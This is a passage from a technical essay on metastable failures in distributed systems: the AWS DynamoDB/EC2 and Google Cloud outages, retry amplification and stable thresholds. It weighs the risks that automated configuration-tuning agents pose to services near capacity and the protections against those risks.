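At 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB in the region could no longer find it. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, which stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They identified DNS as the source at 12:38 AM and restored the record at 2:25 AM.

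The check in step 1 was correct when the Enactor made it, but the Enactor didn't repeat it before the write in step 4. A tuning agent runs the same risk whenever there is a delay between its measurement and its action. TuxBot's slower language model, for example, takes up to 16 seconds to answer, and an engineer could change the settings in that time. One remedy is to label each proposed change with the configuration version it was based on. The software that applies changes can then reject any proposal based on an outdated version, as long as it compares the versions in the same operation as the write.

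The clean-up is also relevant to rollback. A program that deletes old configurations should first confirm that none is in use, however old they are.

### Eleven hours of trouble after the repair

By 2:40 AM customers could connect to DynamoDB again, but they still could not reliably start new virtual machines on EC2, the AWS service that rents them out. Machines that were already running had stayed healthy throughout.

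A program called DropletWorkflow Manager is responsible for the physical servers behind EC2. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes, and EC2 can't start a virtual machine on a server without one. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours by the time DynamoDB recovered. The manager then tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, resulting in what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

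Suppose a manager can handle 1,000 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. With 3,000 attempts in the queue, the last one waits three minutes and succeeds. With 10,000, a new attempt would wait ten minutes, so it expires before the manager reaches it. If the manager still spends time on expired attempts and puts each one back in the queue, it can run at full speed indefinitely without renewing a lease.

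Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease. A second backlog then delayed the network settings of new virtual machines until 10:36 AM, and engineers didn't finish removing the limits on requests until 1:50 PM.

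The delayed network settings also caused a safeguard to take working machines out of service. AWS's network load balancers regularly test the machines behind them and stop sending traffic to any that fail. New virtual machines were entering service before their network settings arrived, so healthy machines failed the test, passed the next one and failed again. The switching overloaded the testing system and delayed its tests, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. At 9:36 AM engineers turned the failover off, which resolved the connection errors.

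An automatic rollback could do similar damage if it acted on a faulty measurement across thousands of machines. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. It also planned to test EC2's lease recovery at scale and to limit incoming network-configuration work based on queue length.

### Vulnerable state, trigger and feedback loop

The lease queue fits the pattern that *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named metastable failure. The system starts in a vulnerable state, in which it can handle its normal load but could not recover from a large enough disturbance. A trigger then overloads it temporarily, and a feedback loop creates enough extra work, or destroys enough capacity, to keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. In the EC2 case, the trigger was the loss of DynamoDB and the loop was the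 repeated lease attempts.

Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it lets the same hardware serve more requests. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, it can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database. Requests time out before their results can refill the cache, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

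### How 700 requests a second become 2,100

Retries create the most common loop. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Users' programs give up on a request after three seconds and send it again, making up to three attempts. An agent then tries a setting that halves the service's capacity to 500.

At first the queue grows by 200 requests a second. After 7.5 seconds it holds 1,500, so a new request waits three seconds and times out. The service still processes requests that have timed out because it can't distinguish them from the rest. Once every request times out on every attempt, the load is 3 × 700 = 2,100 a second. In the earlier retry example, 30% of calls failed independently and the load rose by only 39%. Here the load itself causes the failures, so the multiplier rises to its maximum of three.

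The agent now rolls back its change, and capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second. The load is still 2,100, so the queue grows by 1,100 a second. Almost nobody gets an answer in time, even though every setting is back to its original value.

Huang and colleagues prove that a system can't suffer a metastable failure if its normal load is below

stable threshold = normal capacity / maximum amplification,

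where amplification is the factor by which the loop multiplies the load or divides the capacity. Here the threshold is 1,000 / 3, or about 333 requests a second. Cutting demand from 700 to 400 would not be enough, because the service would still receive 1,200 attempts a second. At 300 it would receive 900, and the queue would shrink by 100 a second. If engineers cut demand one minute after the rollback, the queue would hold more than 66,000 requests and take about 11 minutes to clear at that rate. Then demand could return to 700 without trouble.

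A service can therefore be either healthy or failed under the same settings and demand, depending on what has happened before. A record of the settings alone isn't enough to predict whether a rollback will restore service.

### One second between recovery and collapse

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry failure on a MongoDB database with three copies of its data. Clients waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers temporarily cut the processor time available to the main copy, then restored it.

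| Normal load | Cut in processor time | Length of the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 requests/s | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 requests/s | 80% | 10 s | Did not recover |
| 6,200 requests/s | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
| 4,200 requests/s | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients eventually sent about 20,000 attempts a second, and successful requests fell by about 90% to 600 a second. The database had not recovered when the run ended at 500 seconds. The exact boundary would differ on other machines, and perhaps between repeats of the same test, but a second or two can clearly change the outcome.

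That is much faster than most of the rollbacks described so far. AdaptR4j's first version waited for three bad minutes before rolling back, and Azure's index comparison takes at least half an hour. Those delays are acceptable when the harm stops with the trial. On a service that is close to its limits and whose clients retry, the rollback may happen after the overload has become permanent.

### What public incident reports show

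Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures at companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Spotify. They attribute at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade to such failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted just over three days.

About 45% of the triggers were undetected bugs or engineers' errors, including faulty configuration changes of the kind a tuning agent could make. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers reduced the load directly in over 55% of cases, and in others they restarted servers, added capacity or changed a policy. Reversing the change that triggered a failure was often not enough to end it.

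The survey is more informative about how these failures unfold than about how often they occur. It covers only incidents serious enough for a public report, and Huang and colleagues had to judge from incomplete descriptions, some of which left it unclear whether a feedback loop existed.

They had much better data on a failure at Twitter, which began when engineers tested a core service at peak load on a busy day. The extra requests lengthened the service's queue, which put more data in memory. The software then spent longer on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory it no longer needs). This slowed the requests and lengthened the queue further. The engineers reduced the load in stages, but the success rate stayed below its SLO even after the load had returned to its pre-test level. It recovered only when they restarted the service.

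This loop reduced the service's capacity instead of multiplying its traffic. It did not depend on retries, so limiting them would not have prevented it.

### The queue that tuning left behind

TuxBot's tests on the search engine Xapian included a similar failure during automatic tuning. The conventional optimizer MLOS drove p99 latency from about 50 ms to 81 seconds. The average was already 25 seconds during the first 30 five-second windows. The other conventional tuners also failed. Liargkovas and colleagues classify these failures as metastable and report that the tuners could not recover within the session.

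That may be too strong, because a full run lasted only 250 seconds, too short to distinguish an overload that sustains itself from a long queue that would eventually clear. Suppose bad settings leave a queue equal to 60 seconds of work, and good settings then give the server 10% more capacity than it needs for new requests. The server would clear six seconds' worth of the queue each minute, so clearing all of it would take ten minutes, far longer than the run. MLOS also kept changing settings until the end, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if it had found good settings and left them in place.

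Even a queue that would eventually clear can make good settings look bad, as in the earlier example of a server with a backlog. A request that takes 81 seconds arrives about 16 windows before the one in which it finishes. After a bad trial, a safer tuner would return to the baseline and wait until the queue was back to its usual length before trying or scoring other settings.

### Protections that act on the loop

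Load shedding means rejecting some requests immediately so that the service can answer the others in time. In the example with 700 requests a second, shedding has to bring demand below 333, so the service must turn away more than half of all users for a while. Operators can choose which requests to reject first. During the October outage, AWS held back less urgent jobs on Lambda, its service for running short programs, so that it could run the jobs users were waiting for.

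A tuning agent may be a poor judge of when to shed load. For example, AdaptR4j's bounded reward is −2 both when the service rejects half of all requests and when every request times out. The agent would therefore have no reason to prefer rejecting requests, even though doing so leads to recovery. It is safer to shed load by a fixed rule outside the agent's control.

Limiting clients to two attempts per request raises the stable threshold from 333 to 500. If clients instead keep total retries below 10% of new requests, the load can't exceed 770 a second, and the service recovers by itself as soon as its capacity returns to 1,000.

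An agent can also cause harm that ordinary trials miss. Suppose the service receives 400 requests a second and an agent raises the number of attempts from two to three. Latency hardly changes, and fewer requests fail. The change would pass a canary test, but it lowers the stable threshold from 500 to 333 requests a second, so the service is now vulnerable to a disturbance it could have survived before. The damage may come months later, triggered by something unrelated to the agent.

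Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that the usual explanation focuses too much on overload, which is a symptom. They attribute the failure to components that each respond sensibly to a disturbance but disturb one another in doing so, combined with a poor choice of what to do first. In their simulated retry storm, making clients wait longer after each failed attempt removed the failure without turning users away. So did having the server answer first attempts before retries, which avoids the extra waiting. In the example above, the server would use 700 of its 1,000 units of capacity to answer new requests in time, which would prevent new retries and leave 300 units for the old ones.

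Their account also covers failures that an overload alarm would miss. At a large gaming company, the failure appeared as repeated swings in the number of active servers. An agent that checks only latency and throughput might not recognize this failure.

Spare capacity also works, but it is expensive. To guarantee recovery at 700 requests a second with three attempts per request, the service would need capacity for 2,100 attempts a second. One database cluster in the survey normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity, and it recovered from a severe disturbance without help. Tuning agents often aim to reduce this kind of slack. If an agent cuts the example service's capacity from 1,000 to 800 to save money, the service can still handle 700 requests a second, but its stable threshold falls to 267.

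Stopping a bad trial early can prevent the loop from becoming self-sustaining. Huang and colleagues show that a system recovers if amplification during the disturbance stays below normal capacity divided by normal load. In the example, this limit is 1,000 / 700, or about 1.43, so the agent has to end the trial before retries increase the load by 43%. AdaptR4j's first version froze its configuration only when retries exceeded twice the request rate, which would be too late here. Freezing would also keep the harmful setting in place. A better rule would be to check retries and queue length every second and restore the baseline well before amplification reaches the limit.

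Longer timeouts give the operator more time, because clients start retrying later. When Huang and colleagues raised the timeout in a cache experiment from one second to two, the system survived larger losses of cached data. However, clients take longer to notice a request that has really failed.

All these calculations require the operator to know the service's capacity and how its clients behave. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. An operator could run such a model on each candidate before a live trial. Slower recovery may also be a warning sign. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, 2025) reports that recovery takes much longer as a system's settings approach the point of metastable failure. If a service that used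 to recover from a brief disturbance in five seconds now needs 40, an agent should probably stop experimenting, even if average latency looks normal.

### A policy change that reached every region within seconds

The AWS fault stayed within one region, but a faulty change at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025, spread worldwide almost at once. According to Google's incident report, the failure occurred in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorized and within its quota. Engineers had released new code for it region by region in late May, as good practice requires. But the faulty part ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy data, and no such data existed during the release.

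When a policy with blank fields entered the system on June 12, Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed everywhere. Google had tested the code in a staged release, but without the kind of data that made it fail, and then sent that data to every region without staging it.

A canary would very probably have caught this fault, because the program crashed as soon as it read the policy. It would have been much less useful against the AWS fault, which required an unusual delay in one Enactor while another was cleaning up. The Google case is the closer parallel for an agent that changes settings, because settings are data, and a system built to distribute them quickly can bypass all the precautions engineers take with code.

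Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then recovered quickly. In the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from, because the program had no randomized delay to spread out its attempts. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited the rate of restarts and moved some of the load to other databases.
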